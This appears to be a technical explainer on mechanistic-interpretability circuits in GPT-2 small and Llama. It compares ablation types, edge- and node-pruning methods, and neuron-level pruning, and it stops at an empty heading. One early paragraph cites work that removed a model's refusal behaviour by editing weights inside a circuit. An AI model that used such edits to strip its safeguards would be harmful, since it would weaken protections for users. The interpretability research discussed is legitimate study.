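# Whether attention-head and MLP-block circuits overstate how much of a model matters, and how to check by pruning neurons

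## What a circuit is and three ways it can overstate a component

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how the network's internal parts produce those scores, and many of its results are circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence about one person giving something to another. The circuit has 26 attention heads.

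Circuits are usually built from attention heads and MLP blocks. Both are fairly large, and MLP blocks are the larger of the two, with 3,072 neurons each in GPT-2 small. A circuit drawn in these units includes either all of a block's neurons or none of them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that many of the neurons inside the included units are unnecessary for the task, and that pruning them barely affects performance. So a circuit that includes "MLP block 10" may need only some of that block's neurons.

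Whether circuits overstate components matters most to people who use circuits to change models. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for circuit analysis, lists pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning among the uses of circuits, and cites work that removed a model's refusal behaviour by changing weights only inside a circuit. Anyone who edits a whole MLP block because a circuit includes it changes thousands of neurons, some of which may serve behaviours they did not mean to change. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) raise this concern about model editing and safety interventions, since both tend to assume that a circuit is a module that can be altered on its own. Haider and colleagues warn that their own method, which removes nodes, could accidentally disable moderation or refusal pathways.

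### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. For each token in the text it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, and it passes that list through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. Each block takes the current list as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as a running sum,

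$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention block's output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP block's. Because everything is a sum, whatever one part adds in layer 2 is still there for a part in layer 9 to read. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. A node is a unit of the circuit, and an edge is a connection by which one node reads another's output.

Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. Heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. A head gives a weight to each earlier token and uses those weights to combine information from the tokens into 64 numbers. A matrix then converts these into 768 numbers, which are added to the stream. Each of the 64 numbers is a head channel, which Haider and colleagues call an attention neuron.

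An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers of the stream into 3,072 and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The 3,072 results are the hidden neurons. A second matrix then combines all of the hidden neurons into each of the 768 numbers that the block adds to the stream, which are called MLP output coordinates. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "neuron" for both. Haider and colleagues label hidden neurons M1 and output coordinates M2.

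GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks. These contain 55,296 smaller units: 9,216 head channels, 36,864 hidden neurons and 9,216 MLP output coordinates. From here on, a component is an attention head, an attention block or an MLP block treated as one unit. A coarse circuit consists of whole components, and a reduced circuit is what remains after someone also prunes neurons or channels inside those components.

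The field has no settled definition of a circuit. Wang and colleagues note that they use the word more coarsely than it was first used, when the nodes were features, meaning directions in the model's activations that a person can interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes what counts as a component as an open question. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a working definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and acknowledge that the result depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success. The size of a circuit also depends on what is counted as a component. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but they report a figure of 1.1% because they count pairs of head and token position.

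### Four tasks for testing a circuit

Circuit research relies on a small set of artificial tasks. Each task has a template that can generate any number of prompts. Each prompt comes with a right answer, a wrong answer, and a slightly altered version that removes or reverses the information the model needs.

| Task | Example prompt | Right and wrong continuation | What the altered prompt changes |
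|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | Three unrelated names, so that none repeats |
| Greater-than (GT) | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or later, not 32 or earlier | 1732 becomes 1701 |
| Gendered pronouns (GP) | "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" | "he", not "she" | The name calls for the other pronoun |
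| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | "The parents" | "are", not "is" | "The parent" |

The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which scored the right name higher in 99.3% of prompts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task and scored it by the total probability on valid end years minus the total on invalid ones. GPT-2 small reaches 81.7% by this measure.

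*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a circuit for the pronoun task in which MLP computations matter more than attention heads, compared with IOI, and early, middle and late MLP blocks all have a role. Any doubt about whole MLP blocks is therefore more serious for that circuit. The agreement task is simple in its basic form and harder in others, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with the more distant noun. Arora and colleagues ran it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, so applying their results to GPT-2 small would require further testing.

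### What ablation replaces

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by ablation, which means replacing the part's normal activation and measuring how the score changes. The model still receives some value in place of the original, even though people call this "removing" a neuron or "knocking out" a head. There are three common choices for that value.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. They suspect that later parts of the model rely on the average activations of earlier parts as a constant offset, which would make 0 an arbitrary and possibly disruptive value.

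Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the head is copying a name. The reference set therefore has to be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form as the IOI prompts but with three different names, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and an average over those prompts would have preserved information about the repetition.

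Corrupted-input patching uses the value the part takes on the altered prompt. Makou and colleagues describe it as three runs: one on the normal prompt, one on the altered prompt, and a third that repeats one of these but takes a single part's activation from the other and computes everything after that part as usual. Putting the altered value into the normal run tests whether the part is necessary, while putting the normal value into the altered run tests whether the part is enough to restore the right answer.

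Haider and colleagues use this last kind. They argue that zero and mean ablation push the model into states it never normally reaches, so a pruning procedure may find a new way of doing the task instead of the way the model does it. Patching with "1901" where the prompt had "1950" gives the model plausible but wrong information, and only parts that tell the two apart should come out as important. This is a good argument, but a pruned neuron still supplies its value from the altered prompt, so a neuron that takes the same value on both prompts will look useless even if the model would fail with that neuron set to zero. By "unnecessary", Haider and colleagues therefore mean only unnecessary for distinguishing the two prompts.

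The circuit also depends on the choice of altered prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies in which different altered prompts for the same task led to different circuits, and they propose a method that uses no altered prompts. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. Anyone comparing two circuits should first check that the same ablation produced both.

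### Size, necessity and effect

To say that a circuit "overstates" a head or a block can mean three different things, and the evidence for each looks different.

A circuit's size is overstated when it counts neurons that do nothing for the task. A coarse circuit that includes an MLP block counts all 3,072 of the block's hidden neurons, however few of them the task uses. The overcount can be very large because models have far more neurons than components. The five models in which Li and Subramani compared components with neurons have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 hidden neurons. Only pruning inside the components can show whether a circuit's size is overstated in this way.

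A circuit overstates a component's necessity when it includes the component even though the model can do the task without it. In the IOI circuit, three heads called Name Movers do most of the copying of the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. Whether the Name Movers are unnecessary is partly a matter of definition, because the model uses them when it runs normally but can do the task without them.

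A circuit can also seem important because ablating almost anything does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set of other components, matched in number and type, and counted only the extra damage. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt clearly more than ablating the random set. For Boolean logic problems, it hurt little more, even though the circuit's components were mostly the same from prompt to prompt.

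Overstated effect means crediting a whole component with influence that only a few of its neurons produce. Hanna and colleagues found that patching the direct contribution of GPT-2 small's MLP block 10 to the output cut performance on the greater-than task by 56%. When they patched the direct contributions of the block's 3,072 hidden neurons one at a time, most made almost no difference. No single neuron computes greater-than, but the contributions of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of it.

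A whole component can also be important for reasons mostly unrelated to the task. For each task, Li and Subramani measured accuracy after ablating its own coarse circuit and after ablating those of the other five tasks. With one automated discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did on average. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of hidden neurons were far more specific to their tasks. Much of the damage from ablating a whole block would have occurred for any task, so it is weak evidence of how the model does this one.

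Evidence that a circuit overstates a component in one way is not evidence that it does so in the others. On IOI, Haider and colleagues' reduced circuit keeps 2,120 of the 3,072 hidden neurons in GPT-2 small's first MLP block, so by their count a coarse circuit overstates the block's size. But the model still needs the block, because when Wang and colleagues ablated it alone, the logit difference changed sign and the model came to prefer the wrong name. The model can do the task without the Name Mover heads, but that does not show how many of each head's 64 channels do the copying.

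Small individual effects don't show that few neurons matter, because neurons that do little alone can matter together. The same IOI study illustrates this at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks one by one and found that none except the first seemed to matter much. But when they ablated all the blocks after the first together, the logit difference dropped from 3.56 to −1.1. Three thousand neurons with near-zero effects could add up in the same way, and Hanna and colleagues found that including more of block 10's top neurons made the greater-than operation sharper. Only pruning the neurons together and then running the task on what remains shows how many the model can do without at once.

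## What head- and block-level methods report, and why they keep whole components

The methods that find coarse circuits search in very different ways, but on the IOI task they keep every hidden neuron in every MLP block of GPT-2 small. This has more to do with compute and how they count components than with evidence about the neurons.

### Finding the IOI circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit by working backwards from the output. For each attention head, they ran GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt but replaced what the head sends directly to the output with what it would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. They call this path patching. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference a lot, and they named these heads Name Movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally lower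 the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's, and they named them Negative Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that the Name Movers depend on. An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and collects values from the positions that match best. The researchers patched the path from each earlier head into the Name Movers' queries and found four heads that matter. These S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from the subject, the name that occurs twice. Repeating this step further back brought the total to 26 heads in seven classes.

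All 12 MLP blocks stay in this circuit by design. Apart from some early checks, Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them, and path patching treats a route through an MLP block as part of the direct path between two heads. The figure of 26 heads therefore describes only the attention part of the model.

### Testing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, which automates this kind of search. The user chooses a graph of the model, a set of prompts with altered partners, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC begins with the full graph $G$ as its current circuit $H$ and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn, gives each one its value from the altered prompt, and runs the model again. It removes the edge for good if

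$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that edge and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's next-token probabilities lie from the full model's. A larger threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

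ACDC's search is greedy because it never restores an edge it has removed. In one experiment in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the order in which ACDC visited edges changed the result. The search is also slow because testing each edge requires another run of the model.

The same paper lets the user choose the procedure's units, which can be individual neurons instead of heads and blocks. But neurons would give a model like GPT-2 small too many edges for the procedure to be practical.

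### Why the number of edges forces large units

Almost any node can read from any node before it, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

GPT-2 small's graph shows how quickly this adds up. In layer $l$, counting from 0, there are $1 + 13l$ earlier sources to read from: the token embedding, plus 12 heads and one MLP block for every earlier layer. Each head reads these sources three times, once each for its query, key and value, so the layer's 12 heads have $36(1 + 13l)$ incoming edges. The MLP block reads the same sources and also the 12 heads of its own layer, which gives $13 + 13l$. The final output reads all 157 sources. The total is

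$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13l) + (13+13l)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491,$$

which agrees with the figure of about 32,000.

The 156 heads and MLP blocks form 11,154 pairs whose members are in different layers. Splitting these components into head channels, hidden neurons and MLP output coordinates gives 55,296 units, which form about 1.4 billion such pairs. That is 354 times as many units and about 126,000 times as many pairs, and ACDC would have to run the model once for each pair.

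Large models take a lot of compute to analyze even with coarse units. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges between the heads and blocks of CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Haider and colleagues say edge methods stay at the component level because the number of edges grows quadratically with the number of units. (They write "exponentially" in one place, but their formula is quadratic.) They prune nodes instead, because the number of nodes grows only in proportion to the number of units.

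### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids ACDC's repeated runs by estimating what each patch would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give each edge $e$ the score

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the task score, such as the logit difference, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's activations on the normal and altered prompts. The first factor is how far patching would move the activation. The second is how fast the task score changes as the activation starts to move. Their product estimates the total change in the task score, assuming the rate stays constant. EAP scores all the edges using one run on each prompt and one backward pass, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute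 scores.

The assumption of a constant rate is often poor. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). They estimate that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. Yet EAP agreed with hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so its ranking of edges can be useful even when its scores are inaccurate. That comparison treats the hand-found circuits as correct, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later variant that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

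### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, or EP, treats the search as a training problem. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives

$$\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ on the normal prompt, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge between them. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. One part of the objective keeps the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, and another pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, EP rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

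Training the masks together lets the value of one edge depend on which others remain. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* links this joint selection to the tendency of optimisation methods to outperform heuristic ones. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that matched the full model as closely as the next-best method's did, with 2.65 times fewer edges.

This takes more memory because each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model can no longer add everything into one residual stream and must store each output separately. Haider and colleagues measured about 33 GB of GPU memory and 46 minutes for EP on GPT-2 small. EAP took 21 seconds but used 73 GB, because it loaded the whole dataset as one batch.

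Bhaskar and colleagues describe edges as a finer unit than nodes, which is right for the connections between components. EP can keep a connection from one head to an MLP block and cut the connection from the head next to it. But an edge out of an MLP block carries all 768 of the block's output coordinates, which depend on all 3,072 hidden neurons, so the edge masks cannot remove some of a block's neurons and keep the others.

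EP also has a mask for each node, which Bhaskar and colleagues added because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. Switching a node off removes all its outgoing edges. But the sparsity penalty applies only to the edge masks, so a block that keeps a single edge adds no more to the penalty than any other edge would. The penalty therefore puts little pressure on training to remove a component completely.

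### Pruning edges and weights together

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, does reach inside the components. It learns one set of masks for edges and another for individual weights, the numbers in the model's matrices. Its objective has three terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

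The first term rewards a circuit that gives the full model's answer. For the second, DiscoGP runs only the parts outside the circuit and pushes their answers towards an even guess, so that the circuit contains every part the task needs. The third penalises the share of weights and edges that remain. The two constants set how much the second and third terms count.

DiscoGP sets whatever it removes to zero, whereas ACDC, EAP and EP substitute values from an altered prompt. Yu and colleagues defend zeroing on the grounds that a patched edge still carries much of the information that patching is meant to remove. On IOI, they found that the activations travelling along an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the normal and altered prompts (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.597 when an unrelated sentence was used instead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because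 the altered prompt differs only in the words that decide the answer, and the information that patching targets could lie entirely in the small part of the activations that changes. Because the two kinds of ablation test different things, Haider and colleagues caution that DiscoGP is not directly comparable with the other methods.

### What the methods keep on IOI

Haider and colleagues ran EAP, EP and DiscoGP on the IOI task with GPT-2 small and converted each result into heads, blocks and neurons.

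| Method | Edges removed | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Hidden neurons counted as kept (of 36,864) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.74% | 116 | 12 | 36,864 |
| EP | 94.77% | 82 | 12 | 36,864 |
| DiscoGP | 98.49% | 59 | 12 | 36,864 |

A method can remove nearly all of a model's edges and still keep most of its components. EP removes 94.77% of about 32,000 edges, leaving about 1,700. These still connect to more than half of the heads, including all 12 in the first layer and 11 of the 12 in the last. EAP removes more edges than EP but keeps 34 more heads. One likely reason is that EAP ranks edges individually, so a head stays in if any one of its edges is selected, while EP's node masks can remove a whole head in one step.

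EAP and EP also keep all 12 MLP blocks on the pronoun and greater-than tasks. DiscoGP drops two blocks, and only on greater-than. EP's head count on greater-than is uncertain because Haider and colleagues' summary table has EP pruning 75% of heads, which would leave 36, while their layer-by-layer table adds up to 74. The two tables agree on IOI.

### A node counts as kept if one edge touches it

Edge methods do not output a list of neurons, so Haider and colleagues had to derive one. They count a node as pruned only if it is an "island", with no edges going in or out. They count an attention head as part of the circuit only if the edges that supply its values survive. They then search backwards from the output and discard anything they do not reach.

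Under this rule, an MLP block stays in the circuit if even one of its connections survives, and all 3,072 of its hidden neurons stay with it. EAP and EP both kept all 12 blocks, so their neuron sparsity in Haider and colleagues' comparison is 0%. Neither method prunes individual neurons, so the 0% isn't evidence that the neurons were hard to remove.

The rule is still a fair description of the circuits, because every hidden neuron in every connected block contributes to the block's output when an EP circuit runs. But the comparison cannot show how small EP's circuit would become if someone also pruned the neurons inside it.

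For the opposite conversion, from nodes to edges, Haider and colleagues assume that every node left after node pruning connects to every other. This assumption puts their own method at a disadvantage, and under it their IOI circuit leaves out 93.73% of edges, fewer than any of the three baselines.

Yu and colleagues report that DiscoGP's IOI circuit keeps 17.3% of nodes, but this figure is not directly comparable to the 59 heads and 12 blocks in Haider and colleagues' table. Yu and colleagues count the query, key, value and output of a head as separate nodes, and the two figures come from separate runs.

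### Why removing weights seldom removes neurons

DiscoGP prunes inside MLP blocks, so its row in the table needs a different explanation. On IOI it still leaves all 3,072 hidden neurons active in every layer and removes at most three of the 768 output coordinates in any layer. It prunes the attention heads much more heavily.

Haider and colleagues explain that a neuron stays active until pruning has removed every one of its incoming weights. In GPT-2 small, each hidden neuron has 768 of them, one for each number in the residual stream. Suppose that pruning keeps 1.87% of weights and picks them at random. An average neuron would keep about 14 incoming weights, and the chance of one losing all 768 would be

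$$(1 - 0.0187)^{768} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in two million. Among the model's 36,864 hidden neurons, one would expect none to go. Real pruning is not random, and it could in principle concentrate its cuts on a few neurons, but a penalty on the total number of weights gives it no particular reason to.

The 1.87% comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues. On the IOI task, they ran an older method that prunes only weights, and it removed more than 98% of them while leaving 93.6% of the nodes and all of the edges. When they let DiscoGP prune only edges, it kept 19% of the nodes, including all the MLP blocks. Removing weights simplifies each neuron's computation, which may help explain what the neuron responds to, but it provides little evidence about how many neurons the task needs.

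### Coarse methods also leave things out

A coarse circuit can include far too much and still miss parts that the model uses. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that after EAP had removed about 94% of the edges on the IOI task, it no longer recovered all the S-Inhibition heads, which the task depends on. They explain that these heads work by changing what the Name Movers attend to, so each one gets a low score when EAP evaluates it individually.

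Their remedy is to run EAP with a very low threshold, so that it discards only the edges that look clearly unimportant, and then run EP on the rest. The combined method kept all four S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Gu and colleagues also scored how well each circuit agreed with the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. The combined method scored 0.759, EAP alone 0.698 and EP alone 0.772. The combined method took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for EP alone. They tested only one task on one small model, and had not yet tuned the EAP threshold.

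Haider and colleagues' EAP circuit for IOI is sparser than the one Gu and colleagues examined, so it may lack some of the same heads. It keeps 116 heads but gets none of the test prompts right.

ACDC missed the Negative Name Movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, which makes sense because removing a head that works against the right answer increases the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

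These omissions carry over when you prune neurons inside a coarse circuit. Pruning only removes components, so a head that EAP or ACDC dropped will also be missing from the reduced circuit, and its absence could be mistaken for evidence that the task never needed it. It is safer to start from a coarse circuit found with a lenient threshold, or from the whole model, as Haider and colleagues do.

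## Choosing what counts as a neuron

Before pruning inside a component, researchers have to decide which units to prune. In an MLP block, they can prune hidden neurons or the MLP's output coordinates, and the choice can greatly change the size of the circuit. On a grammar task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as hidden neurons to reproduce the same model's behaviour.

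### Why hidden neurons are a natural unit

An MLP block like those in GPT-2 small computes its output in two steps,

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h,$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $h$ holds the hidden neurons, $m$ is what the block writes out, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, it matters which entries there are. Suppose $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers alone, and two neurons receive 1 and −1. They output 1 and 0. Now describe the same two numbers on axes turned by 45 degrees, where they become $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. Applying $\sigma$ there changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1. The answer is different, so the original axes are part of the computation.

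Nothing similar fixes the output coordinates. Every part of the model that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, so one could rotate all 768 coordinates and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's predictions. The normalisation step in GPT-2 small is a minor exception, because it subtracts the average of the 768 numbers. Arora and colleagues say that hidden neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual neurons, but that output coordinates do not.

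A hidden neuron writes to the residual stream through 768 weights, one for each output coordinate, so its contribution is usually spread over most of the coordinates. If a task needs only one hidden neuron in a block, a circuit made of hidden neurons can keep just that neuron, while a circuit made of output coordinates may have to keep hundreds.

Head channels have the same problem. A head computes its 64 channels with a value matrix $W_V$, combines them across positions, and writes the result to the stream with an output matrix $W_O$. No nonlinear function acts on the channels one by one. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $Q$,

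$$(W_O\, Q^{-1})(Q\, W_V) = W_O\, W_V,$$

so replacing the two matrices with $W_O Q^{-1}$ and $Q W_V$ gives a head that does exactly the same thing with different channels. If a task uses a single direction in the head's output, one choice of $Q$ puts that direction in one channel and another spreads it over all 64. Pruning would then keep one channel or 64, even though the two models never differ in a prediction.

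Haider and colleagues prune three kinds of unit. The architecture fixes the axes only for hidden neurons, so the counts of hidden neurons are the easiest to interpret.

### A hundredfold gap on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared the units on four versions of the agreement task. In the simplest, the prompt is just a subject, as in "The parents". The others place words between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or stop just before the verb of a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers". The researchers used 300 training pairs of normal and altered prompts and 40 held-out pairs for each version.

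They scored every unit on the training pairs and kept the $k$ highest-scoring units. They then replaced all other units of that kind with their average activations and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on the held-out pairs. Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows how many units the task needs. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit alone reproduces the full model's score, and its completeness, which is 0 when ablating the circuit removes the behaviour entirely.

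At comparable scores, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so the smaller circuits were chosen from 3.5 times as many candidates. With a scoring method called RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the gap comes from the privileged basis, and the scores fit this. Hidden neurons' scores vary more widely than output coordinates' and include more outliers, so the top few account for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates are also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden neurons are spread more evenly through the model. Using output coordinates instead of hidden neurons would therefore lead someone to conclude that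 the last two layers account for most of the effect.

### Two ways to score a neuron

Where edge attribution patching uses the slope at a single point, integrated gradients averages the slope over several. For a unit $v$ with value $v(x)$ on the normal prompt and $v(x')$ on the altered one, the score is

$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right|_{v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x'),$$

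where $L$ is the logit difference. The method moves the unit from its altered value to its normal value in $n$ steps and measures the slope at each. Arora and colleagues used 10 steps, which takes 10 backward passes.

Researchers have adapted integrated gradients, which was designed for a network's inputs, to internal units in several ways. The version above varies only the activations. Another, conductance, moves the model's input from the altered prompt to the normal one and tracks how the unit changes along the way. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled adaptation, but note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

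RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time as Jafari and colleagues, and adopted Jafari and colleagues' name for it. RelP runs the model normally, then computes gradients while holding constant each head's attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step, and part of the nonlinear function in each MLP block. The remaining computation is nearly linear, so multiplying the change in a unit by the gradient gives a usable score.

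It is only nearly linear because Llama's MLP blocks are gated, meaning that each hidden neuron is a product of two quantities computed from the stream. With the nonlinear part frozen as a constant $s$, the hidden neurons are

$$h(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling $x$ quadruples $h$. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives

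$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,x = s \odot (W_{\text{up}}x \odot W_{\text{gate}}x + W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x) = 2h(x),$$

which counts the contribution twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient each time it passes through such a product, and the total score stays the same from layer to layer. GPT-2 small's MLP blocks have no gate, so they don't need this correction.

When the attention weights are frozen, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work. This did not visibly hurt RelP when Arora and colleagues tested it on a circuit-discovery benchmark that uses whole heads and blocks. On IOI with Llama 3.1, RelP's average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.01, tying the best of the other methods (a random ranking scored 0.74). Averaged over the benchmark's five tasks, RelP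 and plain edge attribution patching both scored 0.08. RelP's advantage is clearer for single neurons, where it beat integrated gradients in almost every setting of the agreement task.

All of these scores only rank the units. Arora and colleagues ran every final test on the original model, with nothing frozen.

### What the 200 neurons do not include

The figure of 200 covers only the MLP blocks. In each run, Arora and colleagues ablated one kind of unit and let the rest of the model compute as usual, so all the attention heads kept running when they tested hidden neurons. They defined zero faithfulness as the score with every hidden neuron set to its average, so the scores measure what the chosen neurons add to a model with working attention. Haider and colleagues prune heads and MLP blocks together, which is a harder test.

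Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. For example, one neuron in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, appears three times among the top units for "The secretaries near the cars", at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". That prompt has six tokens, including the start-of-text marker, so 200 units could be anywhere from 34 to 200 different neurons.

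Methods that learn one mask for each neuron usually apply it at every position. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position, so keeping 200 neurons this way on a six-token prompt would count as 1,200 units. A method that chooses positions separately can also keep a neuron where it matters and ablate it elsewhere, which may let it find smaller circuits. Haider and colleagues' 2,120 hidden neurons in the first block of GPT-2 small and Arora and colleagues' 200 in all of Llama 3.1 8B were counted differently and also come from different tasks, models and ablations, so the ratio between them has no clear meaning.

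A small set of neurons can still form a complicated circuit. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues pruned the links between the top 1,000 neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Other ablations and other models

Hidden neurons also kept their advantage when the set-up changed. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison without altered prompts, scoring each unit against a baseline of 0, and circuits made of hidden neurons were again much smaller than the alternatives. They then set the ablated units to 0 instead of their averages, and report that hidden neurons still gave the sparsest circuits and that RelP still beat integrated gradients.

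The paper is inconsistent about its ablation method, which matters to anyone reproducing the main result. The main text says every experiment used mean ablation, but an appendix says the agreement runs used values from the altered prompts.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. In Gemma 2 9B they were substantially smaller, though Arora and colleagues give no ratio. These tests used the same four versions of the agreement task, so they are better evidence that the result extends to other models than to other behaviours. Llama and Gemma both have gated MLP blocks, which Arora and colleagues suggest may let a model represent more features without needing more neurons for each one. The gap could therefore be smaller in GPT-2 small, which lacks them.

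### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead of neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

Arora and colleagues compared hidden neurons to features from published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with eight times as many features as activation coordinates. With integrated gradients, circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than those of hidden neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared. In Gemma 2 2B, widening the autoencoders from about 16,000 features to about 65,000 made little difference.

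An autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly. Arora and colleagues allowed the error into the circuit as a unit of its own whenever its score was high enough. Using neurons introduces no such error, and they exist in every model without further training. This is a strong reason to prefer them for counting how much of an MLP block a task needs, since a count of autoencoder features would depend on the autoencoder as well as the model.

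### Neurons for greater-than and addition

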